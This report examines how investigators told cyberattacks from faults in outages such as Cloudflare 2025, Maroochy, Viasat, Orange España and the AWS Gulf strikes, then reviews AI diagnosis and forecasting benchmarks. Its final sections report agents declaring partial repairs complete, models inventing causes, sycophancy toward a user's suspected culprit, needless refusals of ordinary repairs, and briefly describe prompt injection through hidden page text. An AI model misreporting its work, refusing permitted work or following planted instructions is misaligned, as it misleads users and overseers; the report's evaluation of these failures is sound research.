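On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack, mainly because the network kept failing and recovering and the separately hosted status page also went down. They wondered in their internal chat whether the Aisuru botnet was responsible, but they did not announce this as a finding.

Cloudflare's published timeline shows that it took about two hours to find the real cause. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after customers began to see errors. Until 13:05 the team investigated high traffic and errors in the Workers KV storage service, and tried to fix them by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. By 13:37 it was confident that the oversized bot-detection file had triggered the outage.

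The team therefore took a little over two hours from the first errors to identify the file. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* says that the team wasted time looking for a nonexistent attack. That may overstate the loss, because the engineers would have had to investigate the real problems in Workers KV anyway.

A list of recent changes would have helped. Cloudflare had changed the database's permissions 23 minutes before the first errors, and T-Mobile had been installing routers on the day of its outage. Big companies make changes almost constantly, so the timing alone proves little. But engineers can often undo a recent change and see whether the service recovers.

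### The errors that recur

In Illinois and Vermont, people treated a suspicious internet address as evidence of a hostile person. An address shows roughly where a connection came from or went to, but not why. The way to check in Illinois was to ask the owner of the account. At Burlington Electric in Vermont, it was to find out who else used the address, since an address that ordinary people connect to while reading their email will appear in many harmless records. If 2,000 companies search their records for a list of suspicious addresses and 1% find a match for innocent reasons, 20 companies will report an alert even if the hackers have attacked none of them.

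During the T-Mobile outage, people wrongly took the Digital Attack Map as evidence of a major attack. The map's website warned that its data were incomplete and might misidentify attacks. The map also looked alarming on other days. Vice's *T-Mobile Outage Causes Unfounded Panic About a DDoS Attack That Didn’t Happen* included a new screenshot and remarked that it, too, could make people think the country was under a major attack. Comparing the map with its appearance on an ordinary day would have exposed the problem, because a display that looks the same with or without a major attack can't show that one is happening. Prince's traffic figures were better evidence because a large flood would have changed them.

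A single unchecked report often reached the public through many outlets. The Illinois story went from the state centre to a blog and then to national news. Burlington's local newspaper also reported that hackers had breached the grid, and later had to correct the story. In the T-Mobile case, Tech Monitor describes well-known Twitter users spreading the claim until "DDoS" trended. Tracing each report to its origin would have shown that repeating it added no evidence. The complaints about other carriers and websites added little, since many came from T-Mobile customers.

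Several claims came from people who stood to gain if others believed them. Blaming an attack gave the FCC an excuse for a badly designed system, and the company that supplied the data for the attack map sold protection against DDoS attacks. The officials who spoke to the Post may have welcomed a story that supported the new sanctions, though nobody has shown that this was their motive. Asking for the records behind a claim helps guard against this problem. The FCC's staff said for months that they had extensive documentation, but Gizmodo had already reported that the agency had no written analysis. A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. Prince had a commercial reason to play up the T-Mobile story because his company sells DDoS protection, and Cloudflare would have looked better in 2025 if an attacker had been responsible.

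In every case someone also skipped a level of claim, usually by inferring intent directly from a failure. Writing down the evidence for each level separately would have revealed the skipped level.

| Case | What someone claimed or suspected | What the evidence then supported | Time until correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | An intruder using a Russian address destroyed a pump | A pump had failed, and someone had logged in from Russia | 13 days |
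| Burlington Electric | Russian hackers penetrated the grid | A laptop had contacted a suspicious address | Days, in two stages |
| FCC | Outsiders deliberately flooded the comment system | The system had struggled under heavy traffic | 15 months |
| T-Mobile | A DDoS attack hit the United States, perhaps from China | One carrier's network was failing | About six hours |
| Iberia | Only a cyberattack could explain the blackout | Spain had suddenly lost most of its generation | 16 days for the operator; over eight months for the court's ruling |
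| Cloudflare | An attacker might be targeting the network and status page | Both were returning errors | About two hours |

The correction took longest at the FCC, where the people claiming an attack also controlled the server logs that could disprove it. Within hours, Prince could check the claim that a national DDoS attack had caused the T-Mobile outage, because such an attack would also have affected networks that T-Mobile did not control.

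## Attacks taken for faults, and cases never settled

Attacks mistaken for faults are harder to study than the reverse. When officials wrongly announce an attack, somebody usually contradicts them, but an operator that mistakes sabotage for a fault may repair the equipment and never learn what happened. In most known cases, an engineer kept investigating, the attacker boasted or the damage was obvious.

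### Maroochy Shire's sewage pumps (2000)

In early 2000 the sewerage system of Maroochy Shire, a district of about 120,000 people in Queensland, Australia, began to malfunction. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, alarms didn't reach the central computer, and some of the 142 pumping stations lost contact with it. The system was new, so staff blamed installation errors. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the contractor, Hunter Watertech, reinstalled and checked the system, but the faults continued. The system kept no logs, so engineers could see little of what was happening on the radio network that controlled the pumps.

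Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, describe how a Hunter Watertech employee named Yager found the cause. He recorded all the radio traffic and noticed that the corrupt messages seemed to come from pumping station 14, although the station was working properly. He then changed the station's identification number to 3, so any bad messages from its equipment should have carried the new number. On 16 March he exchanged messages with a sender using the number 14, which no station had anymore. When he blocked that number, the intruder switched to another.

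The attack continued after it was recognised. Ten days later a pumping station overflowed and spilled about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. On 23 April police stopped the car of Vitek Boden, a former Hunter Watertech supervisor whom the council had refused to hire. They found a laptop, a radio and a pump controller set to the identification number that the intruder had used that evening. A court sentenced Boden to two years in prison.

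Boden argued that malfunctions or staff errors could have caused some of the messages. He was partly right, since engineers testified that maintenance staff had sent similar ones while trying to repair the damage. Abrams and Weiss write that the problems stopped after his arrest, while Idaho National Laboratory reports that faults did not return to their normal level until October. An attack can leave real faults behind, so continuing trouble after an arrest doesn't clear the suspect.

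No public measurement covered Maroochy's radio network. Residents could see and smell the spill, but an ordinary pump failure would have looked the same, and outsiders had no good evidence of sabotage before the arrest. Weiss is the consultant who later publicised the false report about the Illinois water pump. In both places a control system behaved oddly and pumps failed, so it took records to tell which case was an attack. The Illinois login was traced to a contractor on holiday, while the Maroochy radio log showed a device that should not have been there.

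### Viasat's satellite modems (2022)

Early on 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network began to go offline. Internet providers elsewhere in Europe reported outages too. The German company Enercon lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, although it told The Stack that they were still generating electricity.

Viasat at first gave no cause for the outage, though it did not call it a fault. Infosecurity Magazine's *Viasat Attributes Outage to "Cyber Event"* quotes a 26 February statement that mentions only an investigation into the root cause. Two days later the company told Via Satellite (2022) that "so far we believe it was caused by a cyber event".

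Viasat published the details on 30 March in its *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). Shortly after 03:00 UTC, some modems in Ukraine began to flood the network with malicious traffic. From about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network over some 45 minutes and did not try to reconnect. An intruder had entered the management network through a misconfigured remote-access system, then sent tens of thousands of modems ordinary management commands that overwrote key data in their memory.

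From outside, a botched software update could have looked much the same, because it too would have suddenly left many modems unable to connect. But the timing, which was public on 24 February, already made an attack likely. If a network of this kind fails by accident on this scale once every two years, the chance that such a failure begins in any particular six hours is about 0.03%. Even if a failure at any of 20 such networks would have looked equally suspicious, the chance of at least one in those six hours is under 1%. CANTV's route leaks, by contrast, happened on roughly a quarter of ordinary days. An invading army also has an obvious reason to cut its enemy's communications as the invasion begins.

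Payload's *Viasat Experiencing European Outages* named a Russian cyberattack as the likely cause but was less helpful on the method. It repeated a source's view that this was the same DDoS attack that had hit Ukrainian banks. There was a flood of traffic, but the commands sent to the modems did most of the lasting damage.

On 31 March the security company SentinelOne described the malware that had probably wiped the modems. It found similarities with software that American agencies had linked to Russian military intelligence, but still declined to name the group responsible, according to EuRepoC (2023), a database of cyber incidents. The chronology in CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* shows that newspapers had reported American suspicions of Russian military intelligence in March, but governments did not publicly accuse Russia until 10 May. The NSA spent months on the attribution, according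 to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*.

The UK government's statement *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* called Russia's responsibility "almost certain" and cited new intelligence without publishing it. It also quoted Viasat as saying the damaged modems could not be repaired, although Viasat had reported in March that a factory reset would restore them. In 2023 Viasat still did not know how the attackers had first got into the remote access system.

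### Orange España (2024)

On 3 January 2024 many customers of Orange España, Spain's second-largest mobile operator, lost access to much of the internet for three to four hours. This time public records contained much of the evidence during the outage.

The attacker misused the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a public system in which the holder of a block of IP addresses signs a statement naming the network that may announce it. Many large networks reject announcements that contradict these statements. The attacker logged in to Orange España's account at RIPE NCC, the European address registry, and signed statements authorizing an unrelated network to announce Orange's addresses. Networks that checked the statements then rejected Orange's genuine routes.

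In *Digging into the Orange España Hack*, Madory reconstructed the events from archived RPKI data. The first odd changes appeared at 09:28 UTC. Within about half an hour, the records contained false statements naming the unrelated network, and a few of Orange's routes became hard to reach. At about 14:20, more false statements covering over a thousand routes took effect, and traffic to Orange fell sharply. Traffic began to recover just before 18:00, when Orange's engineers regained the account.

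In *Signed but not secure*, network engineer Ben Cartwright-Cox (benjojo, 2024) found that nearly a third of the networks he observed still had a path to Orange in the middle of the outage. AWS could also reach Orange, apparently because its systems avoid rejecting a route when that would shift a lot of traffic. Someone who tested the connection only from an AWS server might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

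By 14:20, anyone who consulted the archives could have explained how the service was failing. The records did not entirely rule out a mistake by an Orange engineer, but an engineer was unlikely to have assigned the company's addresses to the same unrelated party in eight separate statements within five hours. The attacker removed the remaining doubt by posting pictures from inside the account on Twitter. Orange replied and acknowledged the problem the same day, according to The Record's *Major Spanish mobile carrier suffers three-hour outage after account takeover*. Researchers at the security company Hudson Rock used the email address in the pictures to find the login, with the password "ripeadmin", among stolen passwords.

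The routing records and the stolen account together showed how the service failed and that someone caused the failure deliberately. They didn't identify the attacker, because other people could have found the same password. RIPE NCC (2024) later counted 870 accounts whose passwords had leaked.

*Resolución de archivo de actuaciones*, a decision by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), adds that Orange itself used information published online to trace the leak. The password came from a supplier's computer that malware had infected in September 2023. Hudson Rock had said the computer was an employee's. Antivirus software apparently stopped the malware about 90 seconds after it started, too late to protect the passwords.

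### AWS in the Gulf (2026)

The first drone strike on an AWS data centre in the United Arab Emirates came at about 12:30 UTC on 1 March 2026. On its status page at 14:09, AWS attributed the outage to "a localized power issue", according to a copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). At 17:41 AWS added that "objects" had struck the building and started a fire, and that firefighters had cut the power. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that Amazon did not confirm an Iranian attack and referred the publication to the status page.

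When an AWS facility in Bahrain failed the next morning, AWS again first reported a localised power issue. It did not mention drones until 00:19 UTC on 3 March, almost 36 hours after the first strike. In that notice, quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026), AWS said that drones had directly hit two facilities in the Emirates and that a drone had struck near the Bahrain facility.

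The notice about power was true, since the building had lost electricity. It explained how the service had failed but not why. AWS never denied an attack, though readers could easily have taken the notice as a denial.

Public information supported the right answer much sooner. Iranian missiles and drones were hitting targets in and around Dubai that day, so an attack was a serious possibility as soon as the data centre lost power. After the notice at 17:41 it was by far the most likely explanation, because little else was likely to strike a building and set it on fire that day. The "objects" could still have been debris from an intercepted missile, in which case hostile action would have caused the outage without anyone aiming at the data centre.

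It is harder to tell whether the damage in Bahrain was intended, because the drone struck near the site. *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain*, an unsigned article, attributes a statement to Iran's Revolutionary Guard saying that the Guard targeted the site because it hosted American military work. Even if the statement is genuine, an armed force has reasons to claim that it planned a lucky hit.

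Internet measurements gave little evidence of the cause. Cloudflare recorded more failed connections to both regions from 1 and 2 March, but an ordinary power failure would have had the same effect. The status records were also unreliable about when the outage ended. Pingoru lists both incidents as resolved on 21 April, but Ohlsen quotes an AWS notice of 30 April that the Emirati region still could not reliably support customers' applications.

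### Liberia (2016)

In early November 2016 the security researcher Kevin Beaumont reported that a Mirai botnet was repeatedly attacking networks in Liberia. News sites soon wrote that it had taken the whole country offline. Krebs on Security checked the story with Akamai and Dyn, which both measured internet traffic, and neither had data showing a national outage. The operator of Liberia's undersea cable connection reported no downtime.

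The traffic data refuted the claim about the country, but there had been an attack. Daniel Kaye, a British hacker, had attacked Lonestar MTN, a Liberian mobile operator, and an official at a rival company had paid him to do it. He pleaded guilty, and in January 2019 a London court sentenced him to two years and eight months in prison. Britain's National Crime Agency said Lonestar had lost tens of millions of dollars in revenue as customers left.

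National totals can hide one operator's problems, so anyone who took the refutation to mean that nothing had happened was also wrong. The National Crime Agency repeated the first mistake after the trial, saying in 2019 that Kaye's botnet had disabled internet access across Liberia.

An analyst in November 2016 could have avoided both mistakes. A public Twitter feed was listing the targets that Mirai botnets received from their controllers, and the traffic data showed that Liberia was still online. Together they supported the narrower claim that someone was attacking Liberian networks but had not cut off the country.

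### Ships and cables in the Baltic

Most ships broadcast their identity, position and speed through the automatic identification system (AIS), and anyone can look up the records. A cable's operator knows when the cable stopped working and can measure the distance to the break. If one ship crossed that point at that moment and had slowed down as if dragging something, it probably broke the cable. Crews can switch off or falsify the signal, so investigators also use radar and examine the seabed and the ship's anchor.

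This method has identified a suspected ship in several Baltic cases since 2023, but it has rarely settled whether the crew intended the damage.

| Ship and date | What broke | What investigators or courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Newnew Polar Bear, October 2023 | A gas pipeline and telecom cables | China called it an accident in a storm; Hong Kong prosecutors charged the captain in 2025 |
| Yi Peng 3, November 2024 | Two telecom cables | Sweden's accident investigators could not determine whether it was deliberate |
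| Eagle S, December 2024 | A power cable and four telecom cables | A Helsinki court dismissed the charges in October 2025, finding that Finland lacked jurisdiction |
| Vezhen, January 2025 | A telecom cable between Latvia and Sweden | A Swedish prosecutor ruled out sabotage and released the ship |

Investigators here started with a suspect, whereas the analyst in the invented bank case started with evidence of intent. An anchor that a sailor drops on purpose leaves the same track on a map as one that slips from a worn fastening, so the track's likelihood ratio is close to 1. AIS data also doesn't show whether anyone gave the captain an order.

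Investigators can learn more from the length of the drag. Finnish prosecutors said that the Eagle S had pulled its anchor along the seabed for about 90 kilometres, and a competent crew should notice the loss of speed. The defence blamed a technical fault and said that the crew had not realised the anchor was dragging. A long drag is more likely if the crew meant to cut cables, but it also happens on ships with careless crews. The court ruled that Finland could not try the case, which leaves open whether the damage was accidental.

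Three of these incidents happened within about ten weeks, and many people thought that was too many to be chance. But in January 2025 the Washington Post reported that American and European intelligence officials were leaning towards the view that they were accidents, caused by inexperienced crews on poorly maintained ships. Such ships have become more common in the Baltic since 2022 because Russia uses old tankers to export its oil. That can explain only part of the cluster, since only one of the three ships, the Eagle S, was an oil tanker.

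Investigators' access to the ship made a large difference. Sweden detained the Vezhen, and eight days after the cable break a Swedish prosecutor blamed bad weather, defective equipment and poor seamanship. Chinese authorities led the inspection of the Yi Peng 3, with Swedish officials attending, and it is still unclear whether that case was an attack or an accident.

### What an early denial is worth

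Officials and companies often say within hours that an outage was "not a cyberattack". None of the victims in the four main cases above said this, but several could have said it honestly and been wrong. At Maroochy, Hunter Watertech needed 37 days of logging to confirm that a person was causing the faults.

The value of a denial depends mostly on whether the speaker would have detected an attack by then. Suppose officials deny an attack after 90% of faults, and also after 90% of attacks that they haven't detected. Once they have detected an attack, they either never deny it or deny it 30% of the time. Starting from the 8% rate in the European telecom record, a denial then has these effects:

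| Chance that officials would have detected an attack by then | Probability of an attack if they never deny a detected one | If they deny 30% of detected ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 8% |
| 40% | 5% | 6% |
| 80% | 2% | 4% |

These figures are illustrative. In the first hours, a denial is very weak evidence, however honest the speaker is. A later denial is stronger evidence, but its strength depends more on the speaker's honesty.

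It is possible to know early that an outage was a fault if engineers have found a specific cause, reversed it and seen the service recover. The American denials of November 2026 were better supported for Microsoft's outage than for United's or Marriott's, because Microsoft had already published the cause.

The exact wording of a denial also matters. "No evidence of a cyberattack" may mean that nobody has looked, and it does not rule out a physical attack, such as a cut cable or a drone strike. A denial may cover only the grid operator's computers, as the Spanish minister's first statement did after the Iberian blackout.

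Companies may deny an attack to avoid lawsuits and keep customers. Governments may not want an intruder to know they have noticed him. But a victim can also gain by reporting an attack. Crawford writes in *Utility hack led to security overhaul* that Maroochy's water utility told the authorities it suspected hacking because the environmental regulator was trying to prosecute it. The utility was right, so a self-serving claim can be true. Contracts and insurance policies can give a supplier a reason to report an attack or to deny one, since an attack may excuse it from paying compensation but an act of war may void its insurance.

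Companies listed in the United States must publicly report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The four days are counted from that decision rather than from the outage, and the attorney general can allow a delay for reasons of national security or public safety. The absence of a filing in the first week is therefore weak evidence against an attack.

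Under the EU's NIS2 law, an operator must warn the national authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and state whether it suspects a malicious act. A fuller notification follows within 72 hours and a final report normally within a month. The authorities don't have to publish these reports, so they may know that the operator suspects an attack while its public status page mentions only a technical problem.

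Official records can also classify an attack as something else. Orange España told the data protection authority that it had handled the hack against it as a service incident, and had sent the telecoms ministry a technical report under service-quality rules. The authority, which had learned of the hack from the press, closed its file because nobody had shown that personal data had leaked. Both decisions were reasonable, but anyone counting attacks from data breach records would miss this one.

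### Independent review

Outsiders can rely more on an operator's explanation if someone without a stake in it has checked it. In the United States, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private experts that the government set up in 2022, did this for a few major incidents.

The board's 2024 report on a break-in at Microsoft shows what such a review can add. In September 2023 Microsoft published a likely explanation of how Chinese hackers had obtained a key that let them read customers' email. In November it told the board that the explanation was inaccurate, but it corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Until then, people relying on the published explanation could not have known that Microsoft no longer stood by it.

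The board could not compel companies to hand over evidence, and some of its members worked for firms in the same industry. It reviewed only a handful of incidents, months after they happened, so its findings could correct earlier accounts but came too late to help anyone during an outage.

Newsweek reported in December 2026 that the board had been empty since January 2025. Congress and the transportation department's inspector general can still examine the FAA's failure, and the FCC can investigate telephone companies. But without members, the board could not compare the seven organisations' accounts of November 2026, ask United and Marriott for the causes they had not published, or look for a common supplier or intruder.

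## How well AI tools diagnose outages and attribute attacks

No board compared the operators' accounts of November 2026, but anyone can ask an AI tool to try it in a few minutes. Such a tool is built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Other software lets the model search the web, query measurement services and run code. When the model chooses its own next step, engineers call the combination an agent.

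If someone had asked an AI agent on the evening of 1 March 2026 why AWS was failing in the Emirates, the agent could have made mistakes when gathering web pages and measurements, extracting claims from them, proposing causes or drafting its report.

An AI tool gathering evidence might have found AWS's 14:09 notice about a power issue but missed the 17:41 notice about objects striking the building, because a search engine still held the older version of the page. A search can also return many unreliable posts. Sabin (2026), in *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages*, reports an estimate by the monitoring company PeakMetrics that suspected bots wrote about 30% of the conspiratorial posts about several outages that November. Some posted identical texts about Microsoft's outage. A fabricated statement attributed to JPMorgan's chief executive also fed speculation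 about North Korean and Russian hackers. Filtering out the suspected bots would have left most of the conspiratorial posts in place and removed 27% of the ordinary posts about Workday's outage.

AI tools that extract claims from sources can drop a qualifier or change who said what. A tool can easily turn AWS's notice about a power issue into "AWS says a power fault caused the outage", which is a different claim. One automatic translation reported that a Spanish judge had found computer terrorism, when he had just ruled it out.

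When a model proposes causes for an outage, it may leave out the right one, adopt one the user suggested, or count five copies of a news story as five sources. When it drafts the report, it may change "possibly" to "probably" or cite a page that doesn't support the sentence. Researchers have tested several of the abilities involved, but mostly one at a time and with better data than an outsider has.

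### Finding the cause with the operator's data

Most of the tests concern root-cause analysis, or tracing a failure to the component that started it. Researchers typically run a copy of an online service, break one part on purpose, and ask a model to find the broken part from the service's internal logs and performance figures.

Early results were poor. The best model at first solved about 11% of the 335 failures in the OpenRCA collection, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026). In 2025, *ITBench* reported that agents solved 11.4% of scenarios that required restoring a faulty service.

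Models have improved a great deal since then. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 90 cases from eight public collections, including OpenRCA and ITBench. A case counted as solved if the model's first answer was the faulty component. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, run through the company's coding program Codex, solved about 87%, and the best single run solved 89%. Random guessing would have solved 5.5%. Another setup solved 86% and took 45 seconds per case.

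The improvement is partly due to an easier task. Bi and colleagues told the models when each failure happened and gave them data from an earlier period for comparison. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) points out that OpenRCA supplies neither.

Bi and colleagues also compared Codex and two other simple setups with five published agents whose designers had fixed parts of the investigation in advance. On three cheaper models, the simple setups averaged between 65% and 77%, and the published agents between 16% and 53%. One case, in which a faulty setting made a shop's inventory service refuse every connection from the shopping cart service, suggests why. Requests to the inventory service fell from about 1,450 a minute to none, so it recorded no errors, and all the errors appeared in the cart service. Codex compared every component before and during the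 failure, read the cart service's logs and correctly named the inventory service. One published agent followed a procedure that didn't include reading the logs, and it named the cart service. Another followed the chain of failing calls and also named the cart service. T-Mobile customers made a similar mistake when they couldn't reach Verizon phones and reported a fault at T-Mobile.

A single answer from a cheap model is not very reliable. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest OpenAI model in the comparison, solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases in three identical runs with Codex. When Luna worked as an agent, it solved some cases in one run but failed them in another. This happened with about a third of the cases, compared with 7% to 8% for the stronger Sol. Giving a model more time to reason raised the share of cases solved by only a few percentage points.

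Other tests from 2026 cover different tasks. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) required agents to repair live applications, then checked whether each repair lasted and damaged nothing else. An older test, AIOpsLab, counts a repair as successful if every service is running afterwards. *SREGym* (2026) tests both diagnosis and repair. *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026) and *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) test diagnosis.

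| Test | Published in 2026 | What counted as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | October | The first answer named the faulty component | 89% |
| Fu and colleagues | October | The repair lasted and damaged nothing else | 64% |
| *SREGym* | May | The diagnosis was correct | 73% |
| Artificial Analysis and IBM | May | The agent identified the faulty components | Below 50% |
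| *Cloud-OpsBench* | March | The answer named the right cause | 78% and 68% on two systems |

The tests used different models, so part of the spread comes from the models and not from the difficulty of the tasks.

### Right answers without evidence

A model can name the right cause without having established it. *Cloud-OpsBench* lists the evidence an investigator would need to confirm the cause in each of its 754 cases. GPT-5 gave the right answer without collecting all of that evidence in 33% of cases on one system and 29% on the other. OpenRCA's successor, OpenRCA 2.0, also checks the steps between cause and symptom. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that OpenRCA 2.0 found a large share of correct answers were not properly grounded.

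Benchmarks check a model's answer against a fault the researchers caused themselves, so a lucky guess counts as a success. During a real outage, nobody outside the operator knows the cause, so readers can judge an AI-written report only by its evidence. Lucky guesses would also be common if the question were whether an outage was an attack, since a model that always answered "fault" would have been right about 92% of the European telecom incidents of 2024.

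Models sometimes report a cause when nothing has failed. *Causely* (2026), a company's test of its own diagnostic software, found that agents working without the software reported incidents on a healthy system. They also put up to seven times as much effort into the healthy system as into a broken one, because no measurement showed that they could stop looking. The company had an interest in that result, but Fu and colleagues cite a similar one from ORCA-bench, a test that includes 195 cases with no fault. The weakest model in that test invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. An agent with this tendency would have done badly in December 2025, when people were reporting an AWS outage that AWS said had never happened.

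Unrelated problems in a system also mislead models. *SREGym* added unrelated disturbances to the systems under test, and every combination of agent and model became worse at diagnosis. In several cases the agent found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was pursuing. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) sorts such mistakes by six models into 16 kinds of reasoning failure.

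### What changes for an outsider

An agent working for the public has no internal logs, no list of components and often no exact start time. Bi and colleagues also kept only 348 of the 542 cases they screened, excluding those with several simultaneous faults, incomplete data or no trace of the fault in the records. These exclusions are sensible for comparing methods fairly, but they remove the sort of case that outsiders have to deal with. AWS's outage of October 2025 involved several faults in succession, and public telemetry often contains no trace of the cause.

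*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) comes closer to an outsider's position because its models have to infer the cause of a cloud outage from an incident report that gives little context. Most of their errors came from invented facts and faulty reasoning, and the models often gave plausible but wrong causes. In one case, a configuration change in a load balancer, the equipment that spreads requests across servers, stopped users from uploading files. The model attributed the failure to a "backend service, API, or database", a description broad enough to fit most website failures.

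The scoring software still gave that answer a high score because it counted words shared with the correct answer, and both answers mentioned users and file uploads. Such scores can rise when a model describes the symptoms well, even if it has the cause wrong.

Root-cause tests also don't test whether a model can identify intent. If a saboteur had changed the setting that cut off the inventory service, the correct answer would still have been "inventory". A high score is therefore evidence that a model can locate a failure when it has the operator's data, and sometimes that it can explain the mechanism, but not that it can tell whether someone acted deliberately, who it was, or which state they acted for.

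### Naming the group behind an attack

Other benchmarks test attribution, but only for incidents already taken to be attacks. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) describes a CTIBench task in which a model attributes an incident to a group or malware family, and software checks the answer against a list of accepted ones. Its successor, AthenaBench, stays current by drawing on live databases of vulnerabilities and attack techniques. The paper gives no scores for either benchmark.

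Even a very high score would show only that a model agrees with the analysts whose conclusions serve as the accepted answers. ESET attributed the attack on the Polish energy sites to Sandworm, while CERT Polska attributed it to Static Tundra, so the accepted answer would depend on which report the benchmark used. The original report may also have been in the model's training data, in which case the model could give the name without weighing any evidence.

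*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) divides attribution into smaller tasks. In one, the model must decide whether a given trace is a false flag, as Kaspersky had to do with Olympic Destroyer. In another, the model explains which evidence best supports the conclusion, and the explanation is scored by how much its wording overlaps with a reference answer. As the file-upload case shows, an explanation could rely on the wrong evidence and still score well because it shares most of its words with the correct one.

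### Questions about the news

During an outage, most people who use AI will ask a chatbot what happened. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the largest test of how well chatbots answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found that 45% of answers misrepresented the news and 20% contained major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of answers. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

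Those figures are from October 2025, and companies have since replaced the models. Later tests are more encouraging, though they used different questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and on the more sensitive civic questions no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation. But some presented outdated information as current, and a few changed their answers from one day to the next.

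Full Fact's questions were about topics such as voter identification and asylum support, where the facts might change a few times a year. The facts about an outage can change within hours, as AWS's notices did on 1 March 2026.

### Suggested culprits, copied stories and planted text

People who ask about an outage often have a suspect in mind, and AI models tend to agree with their users. Researchers call this sycophancy, and a toolkit that the BBC and EBU published with their study lists it among the errors of AI assistants. If a user asks why Russia attacked the grid, an assistant may explain Russia's motives when it should say that nobody has established that there was an attack.

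The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, ran a similar test in 2026. They put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. One question concerned a monastery in Kyiv that Russia shelled in June, an attack that accounts aligned with the Kremlin blamed on Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot caught the false premise, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*.

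This is good evidence that current chatbots can reject a false claim about who was responsible once reporters have established the truth. In the first hours of an outage, nobody has established it yet, so the model has to reject the user's premise for lack of evidence. That is harder than rejecting it because a news agency has published a correction.

AI assistants may also count copies of one story as independent evidence. This happens if an assistant credits one agency report to each newspaper that printed it, as could easily have happened with the "rare atmospheric phenomenon" reports during the Iberian blackout. The BBC and EBU's toolkit includes a related but different error, crediting syndicated material to the wrong outlet. None of the tests above measures how often models count copies as independent evidence.

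A few measurements show how readily agents overstate what they have done. Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials. In 595 trials of the harder tasks, which had more than one fault, agents made only part of the necessary repair, yet they declared the job complete in 549 of those. When agents made every necessary change, 41% of the trials still failed, half of them because the agent stopped before the service had recovered. An agent that declares a repair finished too early may also declare a cause too early, though repairing a system and explaining an outage are different tasks.

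Models can also be too cautious. The toolkit lists refusals to answer legitimate questions about the news. In Fu and colleagues' trials, safeguards against misuse for hacking occasionally made a model refuse an ordinary repair, but trying again usually worked. Questions about attacks seem more likely to set off such safeguards than questions about repairs. A refusal is easier to notice than an answer that the cause is unclear when the operator has published a detailed post-mortem. These studies don't report how often models give such answers.

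Someone can also plant text to mislead a model. A web page about an outage might contain an instruction, invisible to human readers, for AI tools to blame a particular country. The model receives the page and the user's request as one stream of text, so it may follow the planted instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Planted evidence can work without an instruction. The fabricated statement about JPMorgan, for example, would mislead a model as it misled people. *SREGym* added disturbances unrelated to the real fault, and they made every agent worse at diagnosis. A distraction designed to support a false story could presumably do more harm.

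### Calibration

An AI tool might estimate an 8% or a 70% chance that an outage was an attack. These estimates are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the outages given a 70% chance were attacks.

Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

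ForecastBench tests forecasters on a constantly renewed set of questions, and lower scores are better. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), the best models of 2024 scored 0.136, or 0.122 when they could see a crowd's forecast. The general public scored 0.121, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.096. Research in 2025 narrowed the gap between models and superforecasters but did not close it, according to *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026).

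*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four leading models on the tournament's 104 football matches. None had a better Brier score than the betting market, but few people beat the market either. The models also picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches. If they agree as often about outages, asking four of them is much less informative than asking four independent analysts.

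A model that is well calibrated about football matches may not be well calibrated about outages. Football forecasts are easier to make and check because teams have long records and results are known by the end of the day. Outages have few comparable cases, and the causes of many are never published.

### Attack or fault?

Fu and colleagues compare 13 benchmarks, including their own, for AI agents that build, run or repair computer systems. None of the 13 tests whether an agent can tell if a failure was an attack. The forecasting and news tests don't cover this either, and the threat-group tests start from the premise that an attack occurred. So none of this work measures how well a model can distinguish an attack from a fault using only public telemetry.

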